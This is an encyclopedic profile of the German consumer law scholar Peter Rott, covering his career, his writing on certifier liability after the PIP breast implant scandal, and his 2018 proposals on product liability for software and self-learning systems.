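# The career and work of Peter Rott, German consumer law scholar

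## Who is Peter Rott, and how did his career develop?

Peter Rott is a German professor of private law who works mainly on European consumer law. Since November 2022 he has been Professor of Civil Law, Commercial and Business Law and Information Law at the Carl von Ossietzky University of Oldenburg. He previously held posts in Sheffield, Bremen, Copenhagen, Kassel and Ghent. He also writes legal studies for consumer organisations, ministries and EU institutions, and co-edits the German law journal *Verbraucher und Recht* ("Consumer and Law").

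### The law he works on

Consumer law governs dealings between private individuals and businesses. According to the University of Oldenburg's *Research* page, the field's traditional core is standard contract terms, doorstep and distance selling, and the sale of goods. Rott's department also covers financial services and basic supplies such as gas and electricity. Its work has recently shifted towards enforcement, the digital economy, climate protection, global supply chains and the use of private companies to monitor safety.

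Much of this law starts as a directive, an EU law that member states must turn into national law. Some directives set a minimum level of consumer protection, which countries may exceed. Others require full harmonisation, so national law may be neither stricter nor laxer than the directive on the points it covers. A country with more generous rules may then have to cut them back.

The 1985 Product Liability Directive (Directive 85/374/EEC) made producers strictly liable for damage caused by defective products, meaning that they are liable without proof of fault. The 2024 Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) replaces it. If a kettle catches fire and destroys a kitchen, the 1985 directive requires the owner to prove that the kettle was defective and that the defect started the fire, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Proving this is difficult when only melted plastic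 remains. The burden of proof determines which party loses if a disputed fact remains unresolved, while the standard of proof is how convinced a court must be before it treats a fact as proved.

National courts apply their own procedure to such claims, but under EU law's principle of effectiveness, that procedure must not make EU rights practically impossible or excessively difficult to exercise. Rott published a book chapter on this principle in 2013, and in its title he described the principle's impact on private law relationships as "unforeseeable".

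Several kinds of organisation appear throughout Rott's work. A notified body is a private organisation that a state has authorised to check whether products meet EU safety rules. BaFin is Germany's federal financial supervisory authority. The Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband (vzbv) is the federation of German consumer organisations, and BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, is the Brussels-based umbrella body for national consumer groups. Such groups can bring a representative action, a lawsuit in which a qualified body sues on behalf of many consumers. Both vzbv and BEUC have commissioned expert opinions (*Gutachten*) from Rott, which are legal studies that assess the law and often propose changes to it.

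### Training and doctorate

Rott studied law at the University of Bayreuth from 1988 to 1992 and completed an additional course in economics in August 1993. The University of Oldenburg's *Curriculum vitae* page dates his First State Examination to 19 January 1993 and his Second to 10 July 1996.

In Germany, law students sit the first of these two examinations at the end of their university studies. They then spend about two years in paid practical training with courts, prosecutors, public authorities and law firms, and sit the second at the end. Those who pass both may become judges, prosecutors or attorneys. Rott did his practical training between 1994 and 1996 in the district of the Higher Regional Court of Bamberg, apart from a few months at the German embassy in Kathmandu.

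Rott received his doctorate on 3 April 2002, when he was already lecturing in Sheffield. The degree is from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, according to the University of Oldenburg's notice *Peter Rott appointed*. His thesis was not on consumer law. Nomos published it as *Patentrecht und Sozialpolitik unter dem TRIPS-Abkommen* (2002), "Patent Law and Social Policy under the TRIPS Agreement". TRIPS is the world trade treaty on intellectual property, which binds every member of the World Trade Organization (WTO).

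Under TRIPS, the conflict between patent law and social policy is clearest in the case of medicines. Herrmann (2003) explains in *Historischer Wendepunkt für den internationalen Patentschutz?* that patents on pharmaceutical products were previously the exception in most of the world. The treaty obliged members to grant patents in all fields of technology, so developing countries without drug patents had to change their laws. *The Doha Declaration on TRIPS and Public Health Ten Years Later* (South Centre, 2013) describes several ways the treaty let them soften the effect, including parallel imports and a strict definition of what is patentable. The most contested was the compulsory licence, a state's permission for someone other than the patent holder to make a product without the holder's consent. Article 31 permits such licences under a long list of mostly formal conditions. Lawyers disagreed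 about the grounds on which a state could grant one, and while this was unsettled, one government could put pressure on another by threatening WTO proceedings.

According to Herrmann, who agrees with him, Rott held that Article 31 leaves governments some room for judgement, which they should use in the light of Articles 7 and 8. These set out the treaty's objectives and principles, and Article 8 expressly mentions public health. Herrmann is most likely citing an article Rott published in 2003 on TRIPS, human rights, social policy and developing countries, so the citation is good evidence of Rott's position but only indirect evidence of what his thesis had concluded a year earlier. In that 2003 article, Rott also held that ethical concerns and food security were the main motives behind the clause that lets states refuse patents on plants and animals.

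His interest in the topic seems to have begun in August and September 1999, when he taught consumer law in Jakarta on a short lectureship from the German Academic Exchange Service. The following year he published one article on adapting Indonesian patent law to TRIPS and another on Indonesia's new consumer protection law. He then wrote a few more pieces on world trade law, but none of his publications after a 2006 book chapter mentions TRIPS in its title.

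### From Bamberg to Oldenburg

Rott had worked on consumer law since 1996, when he became research assistant to Hans-W. Micklitz, who then held a chair of private law at the University of Bamberg. The two have published together ever since. The first journal article in the University of Oldenburg's list of Rott's publications (*Schriftenverzeichnis*, up to February 2024) is a joint 72-page article from 1997 on consumer credit, over-indebtedness and debt relief in Germany. His first book, published in 2000, examined how the EU member states had implemented the directive on doorstep selling.

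From 2000 to 2003 he was Lecturer in European Private Law at the University of Sheffield. His time in England continued to influence his work after he left. He co-wrote the reports on England in three comparative volumes, published between 2008 and 2010, on the enforcement of competition law, environmental liability and personality rights. In 2016 he wrote an editorial headed "Don't leave", on what Britain gets right in consumer protection.

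He returned to Germany in 2003 as a junior professor at the University of Bremen, specialising in European private law, and stayed until 2010. A junior professorship is a fixed-term post in which younger academics teach and research independently, without first writing the second thesis that German universities traditionally expect of a professor. Harmonisation was one of his main subjects there. In 2003 he asked in the *Common Market Law Review* whether minimum harmonisation could complete the internal market, using the directive on consumer sales as his example. The subtitle of his 2005 article on the planned consumer credit directive, "Mandatory Ban on Consumer Protection?", suggests he worried that full harmonisation would restrict consumer protection.

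After two months as a senior researcher in Helsinki at the end of 2009, Rott moved to the University of Copenhagen, where he was Associate Professor in European Private Law from 2010 to 2014. He was then Professor of Civil Law, European Private Law and Consumer Law at the University of Kassel until 2020. While at Kassel, he edited a book on certification and wrote an expert opinion for vzbv on liability for digital applications. He was also a visiting professor at the University of Ghent in 2019–2020 and stayed there in February and March 2020.

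Rott first held the Oldenburg chair on an interim basis. The university's translated pages describe this role as "Representative of the Department" and date it from 2020 to 2022, while the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law's *Peter Rott* (2021) entry uses "Representative of the Chair". The university appointed him to the professorship with effect from 1 November 2022. Information law replaced legal informatics in the chair's title after the interim period.

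He has since used the post to bring together lawyers from several countries for workshops in Oldenburg. Two workshops in 2023 covered the energy transition and representative actions, and one in 2025 covered the rental of movable goods. The University of Groningen, just across the Dutch border, is a close partner.

### Textbooks and commentaries

Rott co-wrote his best-known teaching books. He wrote *Understanding EU Consumer Law* (2009) with Micklitz and Norbert Reich, and Klaus Tonner joined them for *European Consumer Law* (2014), which its publisher counts as a second edition. Rott had already worked with Tonner and Micklitz on a compact 2003 commentary on Germany's reformed law of obligations, in which he covered doorstep and distance selling and the consumer's right to withdraw from a contract.

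Rott and Micklitz wrote the commentary on the Injunctions Act, the statute under which German consumer associations sue businesses over unlawful practices, for the 2017 and 2021 editions of the *Münchener Kommentar* on civil procedure. A German legal commentary explains a statute to practitioners provision by provision. Courts and attorneys use such books constantly, so writing one helps shape how the law works in ordinary cases. Rott and Micklitz also share the consumer protection chapter in a large handbook of EU economic law. Since 2008 Rott alone has handled its parts on financial services, product liability and cross-border protection, so he was explaining product liability law to practitioners years before he proposed changes to it for vzbv.

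Rott and Micklitz have also written studies for BEUC, most recently in 2024. In 2014 Rott and Kai Purnhagen edited the volume of essays in Micklitz's honour, and in 2023 Rott and Micklitz, his former teacher, whom he had served as an assistant, signed a joint editorial in memory of the lawyer Gerald Spindler. Their work together spans at least 27 years. Many of the positions in Rott's textbooks and studies are therefore shared, and the articles he signed alone are a better guide to his individual views.

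Consumer credit has been his most constant subject since that first article in 1997. Since 2009 he has written the section on EU law in Sir Roy Goode's *Consumer Credit Law and Practice*, a continually updated English work. In Germany he wrote the chapter on consumer loans for the first three editions of the Handbook of Consumer Law, which Tonner and Marina Tamm founded in 2011. He became an editor of the handbook alongside Tonner, Tobias Brönneke and Felix Buchmann for the fourth edition, which Nomos published in December 2025. In July 2026 he and Karin Sein of the University of Tartu published a 200-page commentary on the new Consumer Credit Directive (EU) 2023/2225 in the volume *EU Consumer Law*. The University of Oldenburg's *Latest news* page records both the fourth edition and the commentary.

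### Journals and boards

Rott and the attorney Arne Maier have edited the journal *Verbraucher und Recht* since 2017, according to the University of Oldenburg's page on the journal. It covers consumer protection, from contract and liability law to financial services and consumer insolvency. The lawyer Christine Ruttmann runs the editorial office.

His ties to the journal are much older. He published his first article there in 1998, while he was an assistant to Micklitz, whom a library record for *Verbraucher und Recht* (1995) lists as a managing editor for the volumes from 1995 to 2006. By early 2024, VuR accounted for 17 of the 97 journal articles on Rott's list. He also wrote or co-wrote six of its editorials between 2001 and 2016, four of them from 2012 to 2014. That may mean he had some role in running the journal before 2017, but journals often invite outsiders to write editorials, so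 2017 remains the only firm date for such a role.

Elsewhere he has worked as a guest editor, usually turning the papers of a workshop into a special issue:

| Year | Journal | Subject | Co-editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | *European Journal of Comparative Law and Governance* | climate litigation and related topics | Aurelia Colombi Ciacchi |
| 2024 | *European Journal of Consumer Law* | how member states implemented the directive on representative actions | Jeroen de Ceuster |
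| 2026 | *Journal of European Consumer and Market Law* | consumer protection in the rental of movable property | Karin Sein |

The 2026 issue, for example, has seven country reports, including Rott's on Germany and Sein's on Estonia, and an essay on long-term hire.

Rott sat on the board of the International Association of Consumer Law from April 2005, when he was in Bremen, to July 2013, when he was in Copenhagen. He has been a member of BaFin's consumer advisory board since May 2018, according to the University of Kassel's *Prof. Dr. Peter Rott* profile, and the University of Oldenburg still listed the role among his activities in February 2026. He was therefore already advising BaFin when he wrote an opinion for vzbv in 2023 on how to strengthen the authority's role in consumer protection.

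## What did he argue about companies that certify unsafe products?

Rott argues that a private company that carelessly certifies a dangerous product should compensate the people the product injures, even though the company's only contract is with the manufacturer. He has made this case since 2014, mostly with Carola Glinski, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen. Their main example is the scandal over breast implants made by the French firm Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP).

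### How a manufacturer comes to hire its own inspector

EU product safety law began as a way of opening markets. Member states may block imports to protect health, so the EU wrote common safety rules to remove that justification. The first rules were so detailed that the work moved very slowly. Rott and Glinski (2014), in *Ramsch-Implantate* ("Junk Implants"), describe how the EU changed its method in the mid-1980s. Legislation now sets only the essential safety requirements, and private standards bodies fill in the technical detail. The manufacturer checks its own product against the requirements and attaches the CE mark. Other member states must then let the product in and may not require their own permit.

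For low-risk medical devices, the manufacturer's own check is enough. For riskier ones, Directive 93/42/EEC on medical devices also required assessment by a notified body, and breast implants were in the highest of the directive's four risk classes. The manufacturer paid the notified body and could choose one anywhere in the EU. The body audited the manufacturer's quality system and examined the product design. After the product went on sale, the body had to inspect the manufacturer periodically to make sure it was applying the approved system. The body could also make unannounced visits but had no express duty to do so, and much of the PIP litigation concerned that difference.

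### What happened at PIP

TÜV Rheinland, a large German certification company, approved a sound implant design that used medical-grade silicone, but PIP then filled most of its implants with much cheaper industrial silicone. Many tore and leaked, causing inflammation, and women had to have them removed. Rott and Glinski put the number of women affected at about 300,000 worldwide, including about 5,000 in Germany. TÜV Rheinland's inspectors had always announced their visits, reportedly eleven days ahead. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, when they visited without warning.

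PIP became insolvent in 2011, so the women had to seek compensation elsewhere. Rott and Glinski review the other options. Surgeons could not have recognised the bad silicone. Several subsidiaries of one group had supplied it, and under German law each woman had to prove which subsidiary's silicone was in her own implant. A French fund for victims of crime paid at most 3,000 euros.

PIP's insurer, Allianz, refused to pay and tried to have the policy annulled for deception. It later lost that argument in France, where Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that a court in Lyon ordered it to pay one woman 19,650 euros. An appeal court found that it had to compensate 29 others but, the newspaper reported, rejected the claims of two women operated on in Italy and Canada. For many women outside France, the certifier was therefore the remaining party from which to seek compensation.

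### What the courts decided

The leading German case concerned Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008. The German Federal Court of Justice referred it to the EU Court of Justice, which ruled on 16 February 2017. The EU court held that a notified body's role is to protect the end users of medical devices, but left it to national law to decide whether those users can claim damages from it, as Palmer and Campbell (2017) explain in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*. The court found no general obligation to make surprise visits, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. But a notified body that has evidence of a possible defect must take all the steps needed to fulfil its duties, as Wery (2017) notes in *Dispositif médical non conforme*.

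In June 2017 the German court dismissed Schmitt's claim. It accepted that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients, but found no breach because she had not shown that TÜV Rheinland had reason to distrust PIP. In *The Role and Liability of Certification Organisations in Transnational Value Chains* (2018), Glinski and Rott doubted that the ruling settled the matter. Procedural law had barred the court from considering further grounds for suspicion that Schmitt raised, but judges in other pending cases would have to consider them.

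In France, the commercial court in Toulon ordered TÜV Rheinland in 2013 to pay 53 million euros to six distributors and 1,600 women, according to DW's *French court rules against regulator TUV Rhineland*. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the judgment in July 2015. In October 2018 France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, quashed the reversal because, according to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the Aix judges had not asked whether PIP's accounts would have shown that it was buying far too little approved silicone for the implants it sold.

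Three appeal courts ruled in 2021. The Versailles court decided in TÜV Rheinland's favour in January. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reported that in February the Aix court, in a separate case, ordered the company to pay 3,000 euros to each of more than 13,000 women. In a statement on justice.fr (2021), the Aix court reasoned that checking the purchases would have exposed the mismatch over several years and led to surprise inspections. The Paris court also found the certifier liable in May, but held that it had no duty to make surprise visits before September 2006.

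On 25 May 2023 the Cour de cassation ruled on both the Paris and Aix cases. In the Paris case, it held that the purchasing figures, together with large and recurring departures from the approved quality system, had called for a surprise visit (Cour de cassation, 2023). It partly quashed the Paris ruling because the judges had made the certifier liable only from 2006, despite finding that PIP bought no approved gel at all in 2004. The Cour de cassation pointed out that the Aix ruling set the date too early. It made the certifier liable from April 2001, although the Aix judges dated the fraud only from the end of 2002 and thought auditors should have noticed it in November 2004.

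The doctors' newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the certifier's liability was now definitively confirmed. TÜV Rheinland's own account, *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), calls the rulings "another step" and stresses that PIP had deceived the company too. The newspaper seems right about the breach of duty, since the court's published summary is clear on that point. But the period of liability, and therefore the total compensation, was still undecided. The cases went to the Lyon Court of Appeal, the last documented stage, and the parties can challenge its judgments again. Some individual awards are much higher than 3,000 euros. In February 2023 the Aix court granted 13 women an average of 16,555 euros, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

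### Whom the certifier works for

Rott and Glinski started from a 2013 judgment of the regional court in Frankenthal, which heard Schmitt's claim first. The court saw the notified body as the manufacturer's companion, there to help it avoid mistakes, and considered uncovering deliberate fraud a job for the authorities. Because the announced visits had turned up nothing, the court saw no reason for TÜV Rheinland to come unannounced.

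Rott and Glinski called this reasoning circular. If the court was right, they wrote, a certificate shows only that a manufacturer knows how to make a safe product, not that it does so. Yet every member state must admit a certified product without further checks, so products would circulate freely across the EU whether or not they were safe. Since free movement depends on trust in the inspection, they concluded, the inspection must exist for the patient's benefit. They developed the point in a 2015 article in the *Zeitschrift für Europäisches Privatrecht* (ZEuP), and the EU court agreed with them on this point two years later.

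In 2014 they argued that the certifier should at least have looked at PIP's delivery notes as part of its ordinary inspections. In Schmitt, the court rejected any such routine duty. The French court reached a conclusion similar to theirs, but on narrower grounds, because the auditors had PIP's order documents in front of them and the quantities did not add up.

### Three ways to sue

A duty that protects patients does not by itself give them a claim. Glinski and Rott find three possible bases in German law:

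- **Breach of a protective statute** (section 823(2) of the Civil Code). The claimant must show that the certifier broke a legal rule meant to protect people like her. A certifier that complied with the rule is safe.
- **Breach of a general duty of care** (section 823(1)). Here the test is whether the certifier could have foreseen and avoided the injury. Compliance with the statute is only a minimum.
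- **A contract with protective effect for third parties.** German courts sometimes let an outsider rely on a contract made between two others. In one case an architect who had never inspected a defective roof wrote a report on the house for its seller, and had to compensate the buyer.

Glinski and Rott consider the second more appropriate. They argue that the first exists mainly for purely financial losses, which the general duty of care does not cover. The PIP patients had suffered harm to their health. The second would also help patients in practice. The directive did not expressly require surprise visits, but these were common in the certification business, so a careful certifier might have had a duty to make them anyway. The Federal Court of Justice decided Schmitt's case without mentioning this basis. On the third, the law professor Gerhard Wagner had pointed out that the notified body's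 duties are defined by legislation, not by its contract. Glinski and Rott reply that TÜV Rheinland became involved only because PIP chose to hire it and could have hired another body.

Causation is hard to prove on any of these bases. An English court asks whether proper checks would more likely than not have prevented the injury. German courts require proof close to certainty, and the Frankenthal court wanted Schmitt to show that an inspection would have taken place at a particular time and uncovered the industrial silicone, which almost no patient could do. Rott and Glinski wanted courts to ease the burden of proof, and noted that PIP seems to have used industrial silicone almost all the time except when it expected inspectors.

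### Why liability should make up for lost public control

Rott and Glinski argue that liability compensates member states for a power they gave up. States may no longer check a CE-marked device before it enters their market, and they rely on a private firm instead. Liability also corrects a bad incentive. Notified bodies compete for customers, and a manufacturer may well prefer a lenient one, so without the threat of damages they could end up competing to inspect less. This argument has some support from the Cour de cassation, which found that auditors from TÜV Rheinland's French subsidiary played down the problems they discovered, recommended keeping the certificate, and grew steadily closer to PIP.

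In a 2017 article on the Schmitt judgment in the *Neue Juristische Wochenschrift* (NJW), Rott criticised the EU court for leaving liability to national law, arguing that the directive could hardly be effective without liability. He and Glinski returned to the issue after the French and German courts had diverged. In *Regulating certification bodies in the field of medical devices* (*European Review of Private Law*, 2019), they present tort law as a complement to public control, which they find deficient under both the 1993 directive and the regulation that replaced it in 2017. Because the EU has not harmonised tort law, whether women with the same implants win their cases can depend on the country.

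Gert Brüggemeier shared the concern but argued that the state should pay when notified bodies fail, because they perform a public task. Under German law, the victim already claims against the state if a TÜV inspector negligently passes an unsafe car. Verbruggen and Van Leeuwen (2018), in *The liability of notified bodies under the EU's New Approach*, read Schmitt as part of a wider trend of subjecting private regulators to basic principles of EU law. They think this trend makes such bodies more accountable but also fundamentally challenges how they are designed and run.

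### Objections

Glinski and Rott accept that the manufacturer, which committed the fraud, bears the primary responsibility. Under German law, however, the manufacturer and the certifier would both be liable to the victim for the whole loss, and the certifier could then recover its payment from the manufacturer. This answer to the view that the manufacturer alone should pay is weakest in cases like PIP, where the manufacturer is bankrupt and the certifier has nobody to recover from. TÜV Rheinland also argued that it was a victim, and the French criminal courts agreed. Rott and Glinski answered in 2014 that years of visits announced well ahead can encourage fraud.

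A harder problem is how much certifiers could owe. The law firm CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* warns that they may face large claims from distributors as well as patients. German courts have been reluctant to make credit rating agencies liable to investors for a similar reason, as the number of claimants could be unlimited. Glinski and Rott find the arguments against that reluctance convincing. They also point out that the law already limits liability, since English and German courts treat bodily injury differently from purely financial loss, and a certifier is liable only for the task it took on. After the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed, a Canadian court rejected a claim against the certifier Bureau Veritas because its audit had not covered the building's structure.

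These limits help less than they seem to. The French courts also compensated distributors, so the distinction between injury and financial loss does not apply everywhere. There can also be very many injured patients, and paying 3,000 euros to each of 300,000 women would cost 900 million euros. Glinski and Rott mention that the directive required notified bodies to carry liability insurance, but they do not ask whether any insurer would cover a loss that large.

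### Factories, standards and ordinary consumer goods

The 2018 article, published in the *Deakin Law Review*, extends the argument beyond EU law. The Italian certifier RINA had certified the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi, where a fire killed 260 people. No statute required that audit. Glinski and Rott argue that a certifier can still owe workers a duty of care if it operates within a private scheme that makes certification compulsory for its members and exists partly to protect workers. They are more cautious about cases where a company hires an auditor entirely by choice, arguing that the auditor then owes the workers a duty only if the company owed them one and passed part of it on. They expected suitable cases to reach the courts eventually.

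Rott also edited a book on the wider subject, *Certification* (2019), subtitled "Trust, Accountability, Liability". Its chapters cover topics such as data protection, food labels, ship safety and credit ratings. His own chapter draws lessons from PIP and covers the EU's reforms. In 2012, the European Commission had proposed requiring notified bodies to make random surprise visits and test samples, which he and Glinski called weak comfort for the victims. The 2017 regulation made such visits compulsory.

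In the PIP case, the manufacturer ignored a sound technical standard. But a bad standard can do harm even when everyone follows it, because authorities presume that products which meet it are safe. Glinski and Rott discussed this problem in a 2020 book chapter on deficient European standards, subtitled "Between State Liability and Tort Liability".

Rott's work for the Commission in the same period dealt with consumer goods that have no special safety law, such as furniture. The General Product Safety Directive covered these goods, generally without a notified body. The consultancy Civic Consulting studied the directive for the Commission, and the University of Oldenburg's *Veröffentlichungen* page lists Rott's contributions as the German country report in 2020 and the legal part of the evaluation study in 2021. When the Commission proposed a replacement for the directive in 2021, it concluded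 that the directive coped poorly with online sales and new technologies, and that many recalled products stayed in people's homes. Those conclusions rest on a team's work, so they don't show what Rott himself thought. The General Product Safety Regulation (EU) 2023/988 has applied since December 2024. It places duties on online marketplaces and generally requires a business that recalls a product to offer consumers a choice between at least two remedies, such as a repair or a refund.

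## What did he propose on liability for software and self-learning systems?

Rott proposed that software makers should be strictly liable for the damage their software causes, and that they should have to prove it was safe. He also argued that a self-learning system that picks up dangerous behaviour was defective from the day it went on sale. He made both arguments in *Rechtspolitischer Handlungsbedarf im Haftungsrecht, insbesondere für digitale Anwendungen* (roughly, "The Need to Reform Liability Law, Especially for Digital Applications"), an 86-page expert opinion for vzbv dated 4 May 2018, when he was at Kassel.

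The European Commission was then evaluating the 1985 Product Liability Directive, including how well it suited software, connected devices and robots. The directive covers movable things and electricity, and does not mention software. Proving a defect under it is already hard for a simple product such as a burnt-out kettle. It is harder in a house where one company supplied the heating controls, another the app and a third the network, because the owner may not know which of them failed.

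Rott deliberately left out proposals to encourage innovation by reducing makers' liability. The opinion is therefore a case for better consumer protection and does not weigh the cost to industry.

### Is software a product?

A fridge run by software is clearly a product, but lawyers disagreed about software on its own. Some compared a program on a disc to wrong information in a book, arguing that only the disc itself is a thing. Rott replied that wrong information does harm through a decision the reader makes, whereas faulty control software does harm directly. A driver whose brakes fail does not care whether the metal or the code was at fault. If only the metal counted as a product, the driver would also have to prove that the code was not to blame.

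It was also unclear whether downloaded software counted as a product, because the directive refers to "movable" things. Rott argued that this word only excludes land and buildings, and that a downloaded program is stored on a device anyway. The Commission had already called software a product in 1989, in an answer to a member of the European Parliament. But the question was still open, and Rott counted even BEUC, which represents consumers, among those who seemed to read the word narrowly.

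The hardest case is software that the consumer never receives because a service provider runs it on its own computers. The prevailing view was that the directive did not cover such software, since it does not cover services. Rott relied on *Veedfald*, a 2001 judgment of the EU Court of Justice. Henning Veedfald was due to receive his brother's kidney at a Danish hospital, but staff made the kidney unusable by flushing it with a defective fluid that the hospital had produced. The hospital argued that the fluid was a minor part of a medical service, but the court treated it as a defective product, although Veedfald had never possessed it. Rott concluded that a software maker is likewise liable even when someone else runs the program.

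*Veedfald* shows that the victim need not possess the product. But a fluid is plainly a physical thing, so the judgment does not help decide whether software is a physical thing too. The analogy therefore works only for those who already accept Rott's first argument. Gerhard Wagner seems to have taken a different view in a leading commentary, so Rott wanted the directive to state the point expressly.

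The consumer would still have to show that the software had failed and that the provider had not used it wrongly. Rott therefore recommended strict liability for providers of digital services as well. A provider that paid for a software fault could recover the money from the maker. He suggested limiting the proposal to software, because a general debate about services might block the reform. The Commission had proposed a directive on liability for services in 1990 and withdrawn it in 1994.

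He also argued that Germany was free to legislate on software, although its government preferred to wait for the EU. If software is a product, a German law saying so would only restate the directive. Otherwise, the directive does not regulate software, and its full harmonisation does not prevent Germany from doing so.

### Who should have to prove what?

Rott's first choice was to reverse the burden of proof for digital products at EU level. He took the idea from a draft directive on contracts for digital content, which placed the burden on the supplier because digital content does not wear out. This reason fits ordinary programs better than products that update themselves or learn, which Rott describes as changing after the sale. His other reason, that the maker is much better placed to find out what happened, is stronger for those products.

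If the EU would not reverse the burden of proof, Rott wanted German law to lower its strict standard of proof for digital products to the English standard of "more likely than not".

He based this on *Sanofi Pasteur*, a 2017 decision of the EU court. A man had developed multiple sclerosis after a vaccination, and medical research had neither proved nor ruled out a link. French law allowed judges to infer a defect and causation from circumstantial evidence, such as the short time between the injection and the illness. The EU court accepted this, as long as a defect was the most plausible explanation. It added that a rule requiring conclusive medical proof would breach the principle of effectiveness. Rott pointed out that the court relied on its general case law, so the reasoning is not limited to vaccines.

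The judgment clearly allows national courts to relax the standard of proof, but it is less certain whether it obliges them to go as far as "more likely than not". The court ruled out a demand for scientific certainty, but many possible standards lie between that and a bare probability.

A consumer should not have to find the faulty line of code either. In *Faber* (2015), a case about a car that had burnt out, the EU court held that the buyer had to prove that the car did not conform to the contract, but not why. A German regional court had similarly reasoned, in a case about a dehumidifier, that an appliance that sets itself and its surroundings on fire is defective even if experts can no longer identify the technical fault.

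Finally, Rott wanted makers to keep records. German courts already ease the burden of proof for patients whose doctors failed to document their treatment. In 1996 the Federal Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to a company that had installed a backup program without checking that it worked. Since 2017, German law has also required highly automated cars to record the time and their position when control passes between the driver and the system. Rott proposed extending this recording duty to connected products generally. Each maker would have to log the data from its own part of the network and produce the logs if a consumer blamed that part for the damage.

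The lawyer Gerald Spindler had objected that such duties were unnecessary for standard software, because an expert can always examine another copy. That works when every copy contains the error, but it helps much less with a connected system, because examining an identical copy does not reveal what data the device received at the time of the accident.

Rott is not quite consistent about what should happen when a maker keeps no logs. In his summary, the burden of proof shifts to the maker. Later in the opinion, the maker only has to give a detailed account of events, which is milder because the consumer may still lose if the facts remain unclear.

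### Two versions of a smart-home accident

Rott gives the example of a smart home containing a faulty system, which an outside provider controls with software that is also faulty. Something is damaged, and nobody can establish which defect caused it. Section 830 of the German Civil Code makes each of several wrongdoers liable for the whole loss in this situation. Rott applies it to product liability by analogy, so the owner can recover the full loss from either maker.

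If only one of the two products was defective and nobody can tell which, the owner gets nothing, because section 830 helps with doubt about causation but not with doubt about whether a product was defective. If one company supplied both products, however, Rott would let the owner succeed without identifying the defective one.

A lower standard of proof does not solve this second case. If both systems are equally suspect, neither is more likely than not to be the defective one. Reversing the burden of proof could solve it, and Rott says it would, but he does not explain how. Presumably each maker would have to show that its product was safe. If only one succeeded, the other's product would count as defective. If neither did, both products would count as defective, and section 830 would apply as in the first case. One drawback is that a maker with a sound product but poor records might have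 to pay, which gives makers another reason to keep logs.

If all this failed, Rott was prepared to consider making everyone who might have caused the harm jointly liable. He called this a paradigm shift and thought the 1985 directive did not allow it. Legislators would have to limit the group, for instance to makers whose components were designed to work together. The closest model he found was American market share liability, where a victim can sue the makers of interchangeable products without knowing whose product did the harm. His version would go well beyond that, since the parts of a smart home are not interchangeable.

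### Products that change after the sale

Under the 1985 directive, a maker is not liable for a defect that arose after it put the product into circulation. This exception seems to cover harmful behaviour that a self-learning system may have learned months later from its user or from other software.

Rott would judge a self-learning system by what it was able to learn when it went on sale. Users are entitled to expect the maker to ensure that the system does not acquire dangerous characteristics. If it does, he considers the flaw to have been there from the start, even if nobody could see it yet. The maker must also prevent the system from learning from foreseeable misuse or from the errors of other companies' devices. The maker's responsibility ends only where someone uses the product in an unforeseeable way or deliberately misuses it.

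Janine Wendt and Marcel Oberländer had argued that, under fault-based liability, makers should be liable only for errors they can prevent, and so not for unforeseeable learning. Rott replied that a maker already breaches its duty by releasing a system whose development it cannot control. On this view, the fault lies in the decision to sell the system rather than in the particular accident. The argument is strong where the maker knew it could not predict the system's behaviour, but weaker where the maker had tested carefully and had good reason to believe, wrongly, that the system was under control.

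That second maker might turn to the development-risk defence, which protects a producer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the science and technology of the time. The EU court reads it narrowly, judging producers against the most advanced knowledge that was accessible, not against industry practice. An adviser to the court suggested that a Manchurian researcher's paper, published in Chinese in a journal that never left the region, might not count as accessible. Rott added that the defence does not entitle companies to sell immature products whose effects they cannot assess. He did not call for abolishing it, but on his reading makers of self-learning systems could rarely rely on it.

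Some lawyers had suggested giving autonomous systems legal personality, so that victims could sue the machine and collect from a fund assigned to it. Rott saw one advantage for victims, who would no longer have to work out which of several people had influenced the machine. But he argued that the maker must remain liable, because otherwise it would have less reason to prevent errors.

General German tort law already required manufacturers to monitor their products after the sale. In a case about a Honda motorcycle with another company's handlebar fairing, the Federal Court of Justice extended this duty to commonly used accessories. Rott applied it to third-party apps. Strictly speaking, though, tort law gives the owner no right to a security update, because the owner can avoid the danger if they stop using the product. He therefore wanted product safety law and contract law to require updates.

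### Small losses and lost data

The 1985 directive excludes the first 500 euros of property damage. In most countries, including Germany, courts deduct this sum from every award, so someone with 510 euros of damage can claim only 10 euros under product liability law. Britain and the Netherlands treated the figure as a threshold, so the same person could claim all 510 euros.

The directive's 500-euro deductible was meant to keep small disputes out of court. Rott argued that it could not do so in Germany, where the injured person can sue for those 500 euros under general tort law. He preferred to send such disputes to arbitration bodies. Abolishing the deductible mattered more once software was involved, because private data losses are often worth less than 500 euros. He also wanted the directive to protect data expressly, though he accepted that people who never back up their files may lose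 some or all of their compensation.

### How much of it became law?

The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive in October 2024. Like its predecessor, it requires full harmonisation, but some of Rott's ten recommendations concern parts of German law that the directive does not cover.

| Rott's recommendation (2018) | 2024 directive | German law |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Treat software as a product, however supplied | Yes, including software in the cloud | Bound by the directive |
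| 2. Strict liability for digital services | Partly: covers services that a product needs in order to perform a function | Bound by the directive |
| 3. Maker proves safety; otherwise a lower standard of proof and a duty to keep logs | Partly: burden stays with the victim, but courts must presume a defect or causation in certain cases | Bound by the directive |
| 4. Protect consumers' data | Yes, unless used for professional purposes | Bound by the directive |
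| 5. Abolish the 500-euro threshold and the 85-million-euro cap on liability | Yes, both | Bound by the directive |
| 6. Extend the ten-year time limit, perhaps to 30 years | Partly: 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear | Bound by the directive |
| 7. Compulsory insurance for makers | No | No general duty |
| 8. Name data as a protected interest in general tort law | Not covered | Not named in section 823(1) |
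| 9. Duty to supply security updates | No such duty, but makers can be liable for missing safety updates | Sellers and digital suppliers have owed consumers updates since 2022 |
| 10. Strict and mandatory liability for damages in contract | Not covered | Still depends on fault |

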